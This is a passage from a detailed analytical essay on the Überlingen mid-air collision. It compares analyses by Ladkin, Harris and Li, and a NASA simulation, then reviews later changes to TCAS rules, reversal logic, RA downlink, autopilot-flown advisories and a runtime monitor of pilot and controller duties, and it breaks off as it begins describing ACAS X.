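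A perfect reasoner would also have drawn two conclusions that Ladkin does not mention. First, all aircraft at these levels carried transponders, and the air traffic controller's screen showed the heights they transmitted. Any aircraft the controller could report at FL 360 should therefore have appeared on TCAS, which makes a confusion of left and right the more likely explanation. Second, the commander could have inferred that an order to climb probably meant that the Boeing had been ordered to descend, which would make descending towards the aircraft he could see the more dangerous choice.

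Ladkin says he does not claim the crew actually reasoned this way, although elsewhere he states that the message caused their commander to believe there was a third aircraft. His argument is more useful as a warning about other encounters. An air traffic controller might see an aircraft that TCAS cannot detect and order a descent to avoid it. If TCAS issues a climb RA at the same moment because of another aircraft, a crew that follows the RA may climb into the undetected one. In STPA terms, this RA is an unsafe control action, and a rule that pilots must always follow TCAS does not prevent it.

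### Three views of the encounter

Ladkin also used the rational cognitive state to compare what the participants knew. In his account, a single slip was enough to give them three contradictory pictures of the situation:

| Participant | Aircraft positions | RAs | Third aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | Knows the position and height of both aircraft | Does not know about them | Knows of none |
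| Boeing's crew | Know their own position and height, but only the Tupolev's horizontal position | Know that there is one, and its direction | Know of none |
| Tupolev's crew | Know their own position and height, but only the Boeing's horizontal position | Know that there is one, and its direction | Believe that there is one |

This table needs some changes to match the BFU's evidence. The controller's information about the Boeing's height was out of date once the aircraft began to descend. Both crews had TCAS displays that gave relative height, and the Tupolev's crew had read a difference of zero before the RA. The table should not include the third aircraft in the first 17 seconds after the RA.

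During those 17 seconds there were really two pictures: the crews' included the RAs, and the air traffic controller's did not.

On this point Ladkin agrees closely with the STAMP analyses. His rational cognitive state adds a standard for judging a decision-maker's process model, which helps to choose a remedy. The remedy is new information when even a perfect reasoner would have been wrong, as in the controller's position. In the Tupolev's cockpit a perfect reasoner would have been right, so the remedy there lies in training and rules.

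Ladkin proposed that equipment should announce RAs to air traffic controllers automatically, which a STAMP analyst might also propose. He also rejected the designers' view that controllers play no part once TCAS has issued an RA. Controllers can still change what a crew does, so he thought any analysis of TCAS had to include them.

### The case against compulsory compliance

Ladkin disagreed with the BFU's recommendation that pilots be required to follow RAs. He called such proposals premature at best and potentially dangerous at worst.

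His main reason was mathematical. Researchers had proved that the TCAS logic works for two aircraft, but others had found arrangements of several aircraft that this kind of logic cannot resolve, because it treats them in pairs. Nobody had established whether it works for every encounter between three. Ladkin gives an example in which aircraft A and B fly towards each other while C descends towards both:

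1. TCAS deals with A and B first, and orders A to descend and B to climb.
2. It then deals with B and C, and orders B to climb faster and C to descend.
3. A and C are now both descending and may be too close to each other.

He could not determine whether TCAS would resolve this last conflict. A compulsory rule would therefore require pilots to follow a procedure that nobody had proved correct. It would also break with the tradition that the commander makes the final decision about an aircraft's safety.

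In his 2002 note, Ladkin also worried about traffic at neighbouring levels, because an RA takes an aircraft out of the airspace that air traffic control has kept clear for it. Crews who followed RAs moved about 650 feet from their assigned level on average, and the next level might be only 1,000 feet away. One RA could therefore trigger others in aircraft above or below. He mentioned an incident in Switzerland in which a series of unnecessary advisories brought aircraft too close together.

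These arguments show that an RA can be wrong, but not that pilots would do better by choosing for themselves. In an encounter between three aircraft, a crew has only seconds to decide and usually has less information than TCAS about the others' heights and vertical speeds. Letting crews choose also creates a risk when only two aircraft are involved, because neither crew can be sure that the other will follow its RA. Clancey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Kuchar and Drumm in which 24% of pilots manoeuvred in the direction opposite to the RA.

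Ladkin recommended removing the contradictions between the rules, so that any two crews who might meet would share an understanding of what to do. That seems to require a precedence rule. His objection is a better argument for narrow exceptions to such a rule, and for more work on encounters between several aircraft, than against the rule itself.

### Errors that cross between organisations

Don Harris and Wen-Chin Li approached the accident from the study of human error. Their starting point was HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System), a widely used scheme that came from US naval aviation. It follows the psychologist James Reason, in whose model long-standing weaknesses in an organisation combine with mistakes by the people doing the work. HFACS sorts these problems into four levels:

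- level 1, unsafe acts, such as a wrong decision by a pilot;
- level 2, preconditions for unsafe acts, such as inexperience or poor teamwork;
- level 3, unsafe supervision, which includes inadequate training;
- level 4, organisational influences, such as management's attitude to safety.

Harris and Li (2010), in *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, argued that the scheme's military origin limits its use in civil accidents. Air forces and navies train their own pilots and run their own airfields and air traffic control, while airlines depend on other organisations for much of this. In HFACS, however, outside influences can enter only at level 4.

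Their extended version, HFACS-X, uses a separate analysis for each organisation. An error leaves one organisation through somebody's unsafe act and can enter another at any level. To explain how one problem leads to the next, analysts label each link with a type of control flaw from STAMP. The main types are an inadequate control action, inadequate execution of a control action, and inadequate or missing feedback.

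For Überlingen, Harris and Li traced links such as these:

| Link | Effect | STAMP control flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Skyguide's management to the night shift | Supervisors allow one person to work alone | Inadequate control action |
| Zurich's air traffic controller to the Tupolev's crew | The crew lose track of the situation and work together poorly | Inadequate control action and execution |
| Conflicting ICAO and Russian rules to the Tupolev's airline | The crew's training does not prepare them for the conflict | Inadequate control action |
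| Karlsruhe and the Boeing's crew to Zurich | Warnings do not reach the air traffic controller | Missing feedback |

Harris and Li's main result is that the controller's errors affected the Tupolev's crew directly at level 2, without passing through the airline's management. They support this partly by saying that his late reaction left the crew unaware of the Boeing at first, but the cockpit recording shows that the crew had been discussing it for well over a minute. The wrong clock position he gave is better evidence, because it made the instructor look to the wrong side.

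Their account of the Russian rules is also unclear. They write that the left-hand aircraft had to descend and the right-hand one to climb, and that the Tupolev's descent followed this rule. But the Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the Tupolev was the right-hand aircraft. The explanation works only if the rule told a crew to descend when it saw traffic on its left.

#### STAMP's account of people

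Harris and Li borrowed from STAMP because it explains how organisations influence each other, but they called its treatment of people "somewhat limited and under-specified". In their view, STAMP reduces human error to a wrong mental model and treats social and managerial problems simply as failures to enforce constraints.

Events in the Tupolev's cockpit support this criticism. A wrong mental model can explain the instructor's decision, but not why the copilot's correct objection failed to change it. A STAMP analyst can include rank and teamwork by drawing a control structure for the cockpit. However, Leveson's list of control flaws gives little help in identifying problems of this kind, while HFACS directs analysts to look for them from the start.

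The combined method solves only part of the problem. The HFACS category "poor crew resource management" labels bad teamwork on the flight deck but does not explain it. Harris and Li acknowledge that the links between levels 2 and 1 lie inside a person's mind, where control flaws are harder to specify. This is the step where STAMP most needed supplementing. They also say that researchers still had to check whether different analysts would assign the same STAMP flaws to the same events, a test the HFACS categories had already passed.

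HFACS-X also explains a central feature of the accident less well than STAMP does: an RA that was correct and became dangerous only in combination with another order. HFACS-X follows errors from one organisation to another, so it cannot easily represent such an RA. Harris and Li did not analyse the Boeing's crew, whom they considered innocent victims who had made no significant errors. With STAMP, an analyst can still examine why the crew's correct behaviour contributed to the collision.

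Eurocontrol's method for investigating incidents, SOAM (Systemic Occurrence Analysis Methodology), also builds on Reason's model. Richard Arnold compared SOAM and STAMP qualitatively in a 2009 thesis at Lund University. He kept them as separate methods, whereas Harris and Li combined HFACS with STAMP.

### The NASA simulation

Clancey and colleagues simulated the events over time, which let them study how much difference a few seconds made. Control structures and HFACS charts don't show this. They used Brahms, a program that represents people and machines as separate agents. Each simulated person has beliefs and carries out tasks that take time, such as reading a radar screen or making a telephone call. The model included the pilots, the air traffic controllers, both aircraft, TCAS, the radar, the conflict alert and the telephones. Clancey and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether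 Brahms was suitable for studying work shared between people and automation.

The team could change six conditions:

- whether one or two air traffic controllers were working;
- whether TCAS was on;
- whether the Tupolev's crew followed TCAS;
- whether the radar and conflict alert worked fully;
- whether the delayed Airbus arrived;
- whether the telephones worked.

The team ran ten of the 48 meaningful combinations. With two air traffic controllers, the aircraft never collided, even when the telephones and the visual alert were not working and the Tupolev's crew gave the controller priority over TCAS. With one controller, either a working alert or a crew that followed TCAS was enough to prevent the collision. These results support the STAMP reconstruction's emphasis on staffing and the missing alert, but only weakly, because they follow largely from how the team expected people to behave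 when everything worked.

The team then simulated the conditions of the actual night 100 times, changing only how long the tasks took. The aircraft collided in 19 runs. This does not mean that the risk of a collision that night was 19%, because in some runs the aircraft reached the crossing point at different times and were never in danger. The team also found faults when they examined the first runs in detail. For example, simulated radio and telephone calls lasted 2 to 4 seconds, while the real ones had taken 20 to 30, and TCAS issued its traffic advisory about 15 seconds too early.

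#### The timing of the instruction

After correcting the model, Clancey and colleagues examined ten more runs in which the aircraft were on a collision course. They arranged the flights so that TCAS would normally tell the Boeing to descend. The simulated controller always told the Tupolev to descend. Once the pilots switched off their autopilots, both aircraft descended at the rates recorded in the real accident. The team counted a run as a collision if the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically at the crossing point.

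The times they report can be used to sort the runs by when the controller began his instruction:

| Start of the instruction | Runs | TCAS order to the Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 to 70 seconds before the RA | 3 | Climb | No collision |
| 13 seconds before the RA | 1 | Descend | Miss by more than 200 feet |
| 8 seconds before the RA | 2 | Descend | Collision |
| 4 to 6 seconds before the RA | 2 | Descend | Miss by just over 100 feet |
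| 12 to 16 seconds after the RA | 2 | Descend | Miss by more than 600 feet |

The real controller began his instruction 7 seconds before the RA, in the most dangerous part of this range.

When the controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend came early, the Tupolev was already lower by the time TCAS chose a direction, so TCAS told the Boeing to climb. When the instruction came a few seconds before the resolution advisory (RA), the Tupolev had not yet moved enough to affect that choice, and both aircraft descended. When the instruction came well after the RA, the Boeing had time to get below the Tupolev first.

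The danger therefore did not increase steadily as the instruction became later. When an instruction opposes an RA, an analyst using the STPA category of orders that come too early or too late must also consider its timing relative to the RA, since a delay of 20 seconds may make the same instruction safer.

Ten runs are too few to fix the limits of the dangerous period, and the narrow misses differ from the collisions by less than the length of an airliner. The large gaps in the last row also depend on the doubtful assumption that the crew would ignore the RA and stay level until the controller spoke. Clancey and colleagues think the real crew would probably have climbed if they had heard nothing from him. The Tupolev would then have been climbing when he told its crew to descend. The model did not include a crew that first followed TCAS and then switched to the controller's instruction.

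A shortcut in the program also affected when the simulated controller noticed the danger. Once TCAS had issued a traffic advisory, the program made the conflict visible to him if he was at the right workstation, although real traffic advisories are not sent to the ground. The shortcut may partly explain why he intervened between the traffic advisory and the RA in five of the ten runs. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the effects of such an instruction than of its frequency.

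The delayed Airbus had less consistent effects. In one run, its crew first called 95 seconds before the traffic advisory and the controller still dealt with the conflict early, but in another they first called 94 seconds before it and the other two aircraft collided. Small differences in how long the controller spent on other tasks could change the outcome. In the actual accident, the crew first called more than four and a half minutes before the traffic advisory, so none of these runs reproduced the events exactly.

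#### Whose order to follow

Clancey and colleagues concluded, much like Leveson, that people and machines that do not know about each other's actions can together create a situation that changes too quickly for anyone to understand or control. They also criticised the BFU for paying too little attention to how hard it is for a crew to rethink an emergency and reverse a manoeuvre within seconds.

They also distinguish the right to do something from the right to tell someone else to do it. The Tupolev's crew had the right to climb or descend, but were uncertain whether the air traffic controller or TCAS had the right to tell them which. A control structure includes both sources of orders, but does not show this distinction or how much weight the pilots give to each source.

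Formal rules are only one reason a controller's instruction carries weight. Clancey and colleagues mention a Russian pilot who argued in a television documentary that people naturally obey an urgent human voice before a flat mechanical one. His opinion is not evidence of what the Tupolev's crew thought, but it raises a difficulty for any precedence rule, because pilots may know that TCAS has priority and still find it hard to disobey a person urgently telling them to do the opposite.

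## Changes to the rules, the TCAS logic and the air traffic controller's display since 2003

Regulators and manufacturers responded to the conflict between TCAS and air traffic control in four main ways. ICAO told pilots which instruction to follow when the two conflict. Engineers changed the TCAS logic for encounters in which one crew does not follow its RA. Some air traffic control centres began to display RAs on controllers' screens, and Airbus developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the RA manoeuvre. Each change alters a different part of the control structure and creates new ways for that structure to fail.

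### The precedence rule

ICAO amended its procedures for aircraft operations in November 2003, about a year after the BFU asked for a clear rule. Pilots must now respond to an RA immediately and follow it even if it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instruction. A separate clause forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA.

Pilots must follow an RA unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority. Pilots in the United States may also decline an RA if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. This exception is riskier because a crew can look at the wrong aircraft or misjudge the other aircraft's height.

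The rule changes how pilots should weigh two orders but not which orders they receive.

Guidance from IATA, the airlines' association, says that pilots must also immediately report to air traffic control any RA that takes them off their clearance, return to their last assigned level when TCAS announces "clear of conflict", and tell the controller that they are doing so.

These reports affect who is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Under ICAO's procedures for air traffic management, the air traffic controller stops being responsible once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an RA, or once its pilot reports one. After a report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or once the crew of an aircraft still returning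 to its clearance have accepted a new one.

Experts disagree about when an air traffic controller's responsibility ends after an RA. Duncan Auld of IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, wrote in Eurocontrol's safety magazine *HindSight 22* (2015) that the controller remains responsible until the pilot reports the RA by voice. At Überlingen, the disagreement would have concerned the 23 seconds between the Boeing's RA and its crew's report.

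A compulsory rule also obliges pilots to follow an RA that is wrong. Ladkin objected to compulsion partly because nobody had proved that TCAS could resolve every encounter between three aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace for Eurocontrol. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,084 encounters with an RA, none of which involved more than one threat to the same aircraft. These results suggest that two-aircraft encounters, where compulsion helps most, are far more common, but they do not prove that TCAS can resolve every encounter between three.

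### How often pilots follow RAs

The precedence rule can prevent a collision only if crews follow it. Michalski and Drozdowski measured compliance by comparing each aircraft's vertical speed after an RA with the speed TCAS had ordered. They analysed 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not assess 144 of them because the radar data did not include the speed limits TCAS had set.

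They used two methods. The stricter one follows guidance by IATA and Eurocontrol and uses only the vertical speed at a fixed time. The other also considers the aircraft's vertical speed when the RA began, and assumes that the pilot takes up to five seconds to react and that acceleration is limited. The last row of the table combines their separate results for aircraft registered in Europe and elsewhere.

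| Method and time after the RA | RAs assessed | Followed | Too weak or no response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 8 seconds | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| Strict, 12 seconds | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Strict, 16 seconds | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| With allowance for reaction, 8 seconds | 1,029 | 55% | 40% | 1% | 4% |

The strict method is harsher than the TCAS design itself. With the five-second reaction and quarter-gravity acceleration (about 8 feet per second every second) that TCAS assumes, a crew in level flight reaches a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, after:

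5 + 25 ÷ 8 ≈ 8.1 seconds

A pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed therefore narrowly fails the test at eight seconds, and one who was climbing when TCAS issued a descend advisory fails by a wider margin.

IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder issued with the pilots' federation, reported that 34% of crews "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction". Most of these crews had been ordered to level off while climbing or descending quickly, and were still reducing their vertical speed rather than manoeuvring against the RA. When the calculation allows for this, only ten of 1,029 responses were opposite.

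The results were worse for RAs to climb or descend, the kind both crews received at Überlingen. Even with the allowance, crews fully followed only 30% of RAs to climb and 34% of RAs to descend. In nearly a quarter of the cases in each group, they had not responded at all after eight seconds. Pilots sometimes ignore RAs at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft, but compliance with these RAs was also poor above 29,000 feet.

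Airline crews did better than crews of business jets. With the allowance, they fully followed 59% of RAs, against 40% for business aviation.

Aircraft also tended to pass closer together when crews did not follow their RAs. Among encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and 1 nautical mile horizontally, four crews who followed an RA to descend passed the other aircraft by an average of 407 feet, while two who did the opposite passed by an average of 60 feet. Six crews are too few to measure the benefit of compliance reliably, but the difference is in the direction expected from the design of TCAS.

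The study does not show whether the precedence rule worked. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews failed to comply, so their data do not distinguish crews that had received a contrary instruction from crews that were merely slow. They also have no comparable sample from before 2003. The 24% of opposite responses that Kuchar and Drumm reported in 2007 could serve as one only if it were known how they treated late reactions.

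### A near-collision in Switzerland, 2011

One encounter shows that a crew can still abandon an RA to follow a controller's instruction. On 10 June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus A319 was descending towards Stuttgart while a Hahn Air Premier, a small business jet, was climbing out of Zurich in almost the opposite direction. According to the Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165*, a controller in Geneva had cleared the Airbus to FL 250 by radio but entered FL 280 in the computer system. His colleagues therefore expected the Airbus to level off above the Premier, which was cleared to climb to FL 270.

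| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:36:49 | Zurich tells the Airbus's crew to maintain FL 270 |
| 08:36:57 | TCAS orders the Airbus to keep descending |
| 08:36:59 | TCAS orders the Premier to climb; the ground conflict alert goes off in Geneva |
| 08:37:08 | An air traffic controller in Geneva tells the Premier's crew to descend immediately |
| 08:37:13 | The Premier stops climbing and begins to descend |
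| 08:37:25 | TCAS orders the Airbus to increase its descent; Geneva tells the Premier's crew to follow TCAS |
| 08:37:31 | TCAS reverses the Airbus's RA to a climb and allows the Premier to keep descending |
| 08:37:39 | TCAS announces "clear of conflict" in both aircraft |

Both crews received contradictory orders. The Airbus's crew had just levelled off as Zurich had asked, but followed the RA to descend. The Premier's crew followed their RA to climb but then abandoned it, so both aircraft were descending, as at Überlingen. Radar showed them 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically at their closest, while the Airbus's TCAS memory recorded a vertical distance of 130 feet. The investigators classified the encounter as having a high risk of collision.

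At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had begun to descend before their RA, but the Premier's crew had already been following TCAS for several seconds when someone urgently told them to do the opposite. An instruction can therefore lead a crew to stop following an RA as well as keep them from starting to follow one.

Inexperience does not obviously explain the failure, since both of the Premier's pilots had qualified as commanders and the one flying had more than 8,000 hours, whereas the copilot flying the Airbus had 278. The Premier pilots' most recent training that covered TCAS had ended ten weeks earlier. The investigators, whose analysis Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, noted that the crew knew about Überlingen but concluded that they were not familiar enough with using TCAS. This describes the failure more than it explains it, since an analyst using STAMP would still ask why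 repeated training had not prepared them for an urgent instruction from the ground.

The ground conflict alert also contributed to the conflict it was meant to prevent. After the BFU published its report, Skyguide studies found that this alert and an RA could occur almost together. FlightGlobal reported at the time that an air traffic controller might then give an instruction to a crew already dealing with an RA. In Geneva the two warnings came in the same second, and the controller responded nine seconds later with the order to descend. The alert can come much later when aircraft are climbing and descending quickly towards each other than when they are at the same level, as they were at Überlingen.

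Spoken reports failed too. The Premier's crew could not report their RA because the frequency was busy. The Airbus's crew reported theirs at 08:37:12, but to Zurich, on a different frequency from the Premier. The Geneva controller realised that TCAS was probably active and told the Premier's crew to follow it. The crew answered that they were doing so, but they were descending against an RA to climb, which remained in force for another six seconds.

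### Reversals in TCAS version 7.1

TCAS did not reverse the resolution advisories (RAs) at Überlingen because the aircraft stayed too close in altitude. Tony Licu, a safety manager at Eurocontrol, describes this in *HindSight 22* as a logic flaw that engineers already knew about.

Version 7.1 adds a check on whether each aircraft is obeying its RA. If two aircraft with TCAS continue to converge because one is moving the wrong way, the system can reverse the RA of the aircraft that is complying. The two units still coordinate, so the other aircraft receives an RA that matches the direction it is already moving. Version 7.1 can also reverse an RA when an aircraft without TCAS moves in the same vertical direction as the aircraft trying to avoid it.

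At Überlingen, reversing the TCAS advisories would have meant telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew would then have received the same instruction from TCAS and the air traffic controller.

A rough calculation shows how much a reversal could have achieved. Suppose that it came at 21:35:12, 20 seconds before the collision, when radar showed the Boeing at about 35,900 feet. The Boeing was descending at about 25 feet per second. TCAS expects pilots to react to a reversal in 2.5 seconds and then accelerate at 0.35 times gravity, or about 11 feet per second every second:

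1. During the reaction time the Boeing loses about 60 feet.
2. It then takes about 4.4 seconds to change from descending at 25 feet per second to climbing at the same rate, ending at the height where the change began.
3. In the remaining 13 seconds it gains about 330 feet.

The Boeing would have reached about 36,200 feet, while the Tupolev was at 34,890 feet at the time of the collision. The result depends on when version 7.1 would have issued the reversal, but it shows that even a late reversal could have left a large vertical gap.

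In the Swiss encounter, TCAS did not reverse the RAs until 18 seconds after the Premier had begun to descend. By then the Premier was 100 feet below the Airbus. The delay fits the version 7 condition that the aircraft must already be about 100 feet apart in the new direction before a reversal.

The change reached aircraft slowly. Licu wrote in 2015 that Europe had only very recently finished installing version 7.1, and that the rest of the world would take longer. One reason is that the TCAS logic is hard to change. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe it as a large set of handwritten rules applied to simple projections of each aircraft's path. Changing one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. This difficulty helped motivate ACAS X, a later system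 that derives its advisories by optimisation.

Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken RA "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off", which describes the required result. The older RA meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but according to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and dispatchers, many crews increased their vertical speed instead.

There is little evidence from actual flights about the new reversal logic. In Michalski and Drozdowski's sample, TCAS changed the first RA in 169 cases, but only five of these changes were reversals. By the strict method, crews followed two of the five, exceeded the required speed in one, responded too weakly in another and did the opposite in the last.

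The new logic must also distinguish a crew that is slow to comply from one that will not. If TCAS reverses the RAs just as a slow crew begins to obey, both aircraft may briefly move in the same direction. The Tupolev's commander pulled his control column back six seconds after the RA, while the crew were still disagreeing about what to do. If he had gone on to climb, a reversal at that moment would have sent the Boeing up towards him. Prompt compliance therefore remains important even with better reversal logic.

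### Displaying RAs to the air traffic controller

RA downlink adds the feedback that was missing between TCAS and the ground. When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder can include the details in its replies to a Mode S radar, and the radar system can pass them to the controller's screen. Michalski and Drozdowski took their data from these messages, which shows that the technology works on a large scale.

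Licu supports using the display because pilots have to fly the manoeuvre before they can report it. Their reports often come late, and under stress they may leave out their call sign or use the wrong words. The display would show controllers at once why an aircraft was leaving its clearance. He also thinks that legal concerns influenced many of the centres that adopted it first, because a court might ask why they had withheld information that could have prevented a collision.

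The possible benefit depends on when the controller gives an instruction. At Überlingen the air traffic controller's first instruction ended as the RAs began, so no display could have prevented it. The second began seven seconds later, at 21:35:03. If the RA had appeared with the radar picture of 21:35:00, he would have had three seconds to notice it before he repeated the order. With a processing delay of more than four seconds, the RA might not have appeared until the next picture, at 21:35:12, too late to stop him.

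The air traffic controller had more time in the Swiss case. The radar picture updated every four seconds, and the instruction to the Premier's crew came nine seconds after their RA. If the display had shown the RA promptly, the controller would have had at least five seconds to see that it was an RA to climb. RA downlink is thus best suited to preventing instructions that come some time after an RA. It would do little to prevent instructions given a few seconds before an RA, which were the most dangerous in the simulation by Clancey and colleagues.

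Auld, whose article has the title "Why TCAS Downlinking is a bad idea", raises several objections:

- **Delay:** the longer an RA takes to reach the screen, the less useful it is. German air traffic control has shown that almost immediate transmission is possible, but this requires extensive changes to ground equipment.
- **False RAs:** some messages report RAs that no crew has received. A strict filter may remove real RAs, while a loose one may overload the air traffic controller.
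- **Competing alerts:** an RA and a ground conflict alert may appear together, and somebody has to decide which takes priority.
- **Uneven information:** one air traffic controller may see an RA that a colleague in a neighbouring sector or country does not.
- **Loss of independence:** the designers intended TCAS to work separately from ground systems, and involving more people in a last-second warning creates more chances for confusion.

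False messages are a real problem, since Michalski and Drozdowski also had to remove corrupted and inconsistent ones. Overload is also a reasonable worry. In Geneva, the RA would have appeared within seconds of the conflict alert, on the screen of a controller who did not know which frequency the Airbus was using. The independence argument is weaker, because controllers and TCAS still affect each other through the pilots even when the RA is withheld from controllers.

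The hardest objection concerns responsibility. Auld argues that a pilot's report establishes that TCAS has issued an RA, that the crew are following it, and that the aircraft is leaving its clearance. He thinks an automatic message establishes only that an RA exists, and he doubts even that while false messages occur. If the screen shows an RA to climb and the aircraft descends, the rules do not specify whether the air traffic controller should intervene.

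A crew's spoken report can be wrong about whether they are following TCAS. The Premier's crew said that they were following it while they were descending against it. An automatic message beside the aircraft's altitude would have revealed the contradiction, but the air traffic controller would still have needed to know how to respond. The instruction "follow TCAS" is an obvious candidate for a standard response. It supports the RA without adding another manoeuvre, although it could confuse a crew who have a good safety reason not to comply.

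Licu describes three possible policies for showing RAs on the air traffic controller's display. Under "for information only", the display would not change anyone's duties. Under "same as pilot report", an RA on the screen would have the same effect as a report by radio, which would require new ICAO rules. Under "don't even think about it", RAs would not be displayed, because seeing them might tempt a controller to intervene.

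By 2015 some air navigation services had switched RA downlink on, and others had left it off or were undecided. All the early users that Licu knew of had chosen to use it "for information only". They were generally satisfied but did not consider it a major improvement, and studies done before its introduction had not shown convincing benefits either. IFATCA rejected it until ICAO defined procedures and responsibilities.

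Using the display only to inform air traffic controllers avoids new rules but puts them in an awkward position. They may know about an RA and still be formally responsible for separation, at least on Auld's reading, even though any instruction they give could make matters worse. This is a strong reason to decide controllers' duties and the technology together.

Mode S can also help earlier in an encounter. The Airbus sent the level its crew had selected, FL 250, more than two and a half minutes before the conflict alert in Geneva. The centres had no system that compared this level with the FL 280 in the computer. Such a comparison would have exposed the original mistake in time for an ordinary correction, before there was any RA that the correction could contradict.

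### RAs flown by the autopilot

Airbus connected TCAS to the aircraft's flight guidance. When an RA comes, the autopilot flies the required manoeuvre if it is on; otherwise, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly it. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents the function as a response to Eurocontrol's finding that more than 40% of RAs are not followed correctly.

Auld considers this far more useful than RA downlink because the autopilot can react within the expected time and hold the required vertical speed. This should correct the weak and late responses that make up most of the failures in the European data, and also help the other aircraft, whose TCAS advisory is based on a correct response.

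In the control structure, the function creates a direct path from TCAS to the aircraft. The air traffic controller's instruction still goes to the pilots, but they must override the autopilot to follow it, whereas on older aircraft they had to act to follow the RA. This change might have helped the Tupolev's crew during their disagreement, since an aircraft already climbing would have given them a reason to continue climbing.

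The benefit depends on leaving the autopilot on. The Premier's pilot switched it off after the traffic advisory, and the Airbus's copilot did so to level off as Zurich had instructed. Both did this before their RAs, so even with the new function they would have received only visual guidance. Airlines therefore have to change the habits pilots learned for manual RAs, and a late instruction from an air traffic controller could still prompt a crew to take over from the autopilot.

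The direct path also makes the aircraft respond faster to a wrong RA, such as one based on a false altitude. Pilots have less time to recognise the problem, and they may hesitate to override a system that is usually right. Michalski and Drozdowski's results by aircraft type do not separate aircraft with the function from those without it, so they do not show how much it improves compliance or how often crews disconnect it.

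A related Airbus function, TCAS Alert Prevention, reduces the number of RAs. Many RAs occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned level and TCAS cannot detect that it will level off 1,000 feet from another aircraft. The function slows the climb or descent as the aircraft nears that level. Orders to level off made up 65% of the first RAs in the European sample, so the potential effect is large. Fewer RAs also mean fewer chances for a controller's instruction to contradict one. The function would not have prevented the RAs at Überlingen, where both aircraft were at the same level.

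### A monitor for the duties of pilots and air traffic controllers

Even with all these remedies, pilots and air traffic controllers still have several duties that begin and end within seconds. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether they fulfil these duties. The software converts radio speech to text, uses a language model to identify instructions and replies, and combines these with aircraft movement data in a timeline. It then tests the timeline against formulas based on ICAO documents.

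The formulas use temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about time. Here G means "at every moment", and F with a limit means "at some point within that many seconds". Three of the rules for an RA to climb are, in simplified form:

- G (RA to climb → F≤5 the aircraft is climbing)
- G (RA to climb → not F≤d the aircraft is descending), where d is a time limit
- G (RA active → the air traffic controller does not order a descent)

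An order to descend is valid or invalid depending on whether a resolution advisory (RA) is active. A later reversal of the RA lifts the ban on descending.

Luvini and colleagues reconstructed the Überlingen accident from the BFU's report and ran it through the monitor. At 21:35:01, five seconds after the Tupolev's RA and 31 seconds before the collision, the monitor reported that the Tupolev was descending when it should have been climbing, and that its crew had not told the air traffic controller about the RA. At 21:35:03 it flagged the controller's second instruction as a violation because an RA was active.

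The formula behind the last result is stricter than the ICAO rule. Under that rule, an air traffic controller must not try to change an aircraft's flight path after a pilot reports an RA, but the formula applies as soon as the RA is issued. Nobody had reported an RA to Zurich by 21:35:03, so the controller had not broken the ICAO rule, even though the monitor correctly identified an unsafe control action in STAMP's sense. A formula for the ICAO rule would have to include the pilot's report.

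The five-second limit could also cause false alarms, because an aircraft that is already descending takes longer to start climbing. A crew in the Tupolev's position who pulled up at the fifth second would be responding as the designers expected, but the monitor would still report them.

The tests provide little evidence of how reliably the monitor handles RAs. It gave the correct result in all 1,495 artificial situations, but these did not cover the rules on RAs, which Luvini and colleagues tested only on Überlingen. They also tested the full system on three busy hours of traffic at an airport near Pittsburgh, in which they had found 12 violations, mostly concerning pilots' replies to instructions. With the most accurate language model, the scores correspond to detecting 11 of the 12 violations and raising three false alarms, compared with eight violations and six false alarms for the faster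 model that they recommend for live use.

A live version would need data on RAs as they happen, from RA downlink or a similar source. At Überlingen it could have warned the air traffic controller two seconds before he repeated his instruction, which is hardly enough time to read the warning and stop. He would have had longer to correct the instruction, but only if the rules specified what to say to a crew descending against an RA. Luvini and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to study how people would use the alerts, including false ones, under a heavy workload.

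## Learned advisories and air traffic controllers who disagree with them, from the 2010s to 2026

Pilots must follow an RA, but an air traffic controller may refuse advice from software on the ground. The controller may have caught a software error, made a mistake, or preferred another safe solution. Which of these explains the refusal depends partly on how the software produced the advice.

Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand. For ACAS X, they specified a model of encounters and a set of penalties, from which a computer calculated the best advisory for each situation. More recently, researchers have trained software on examples or in simulation, which leaves no written rule to consult when a recommendation looks wrong.

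### How ACAS X calculates its advisories

The FAA began supporting the development of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, around 2010. ACAS Xa is meant to replace TCAS on airliners and issues the same vertical advisories. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also order turns.

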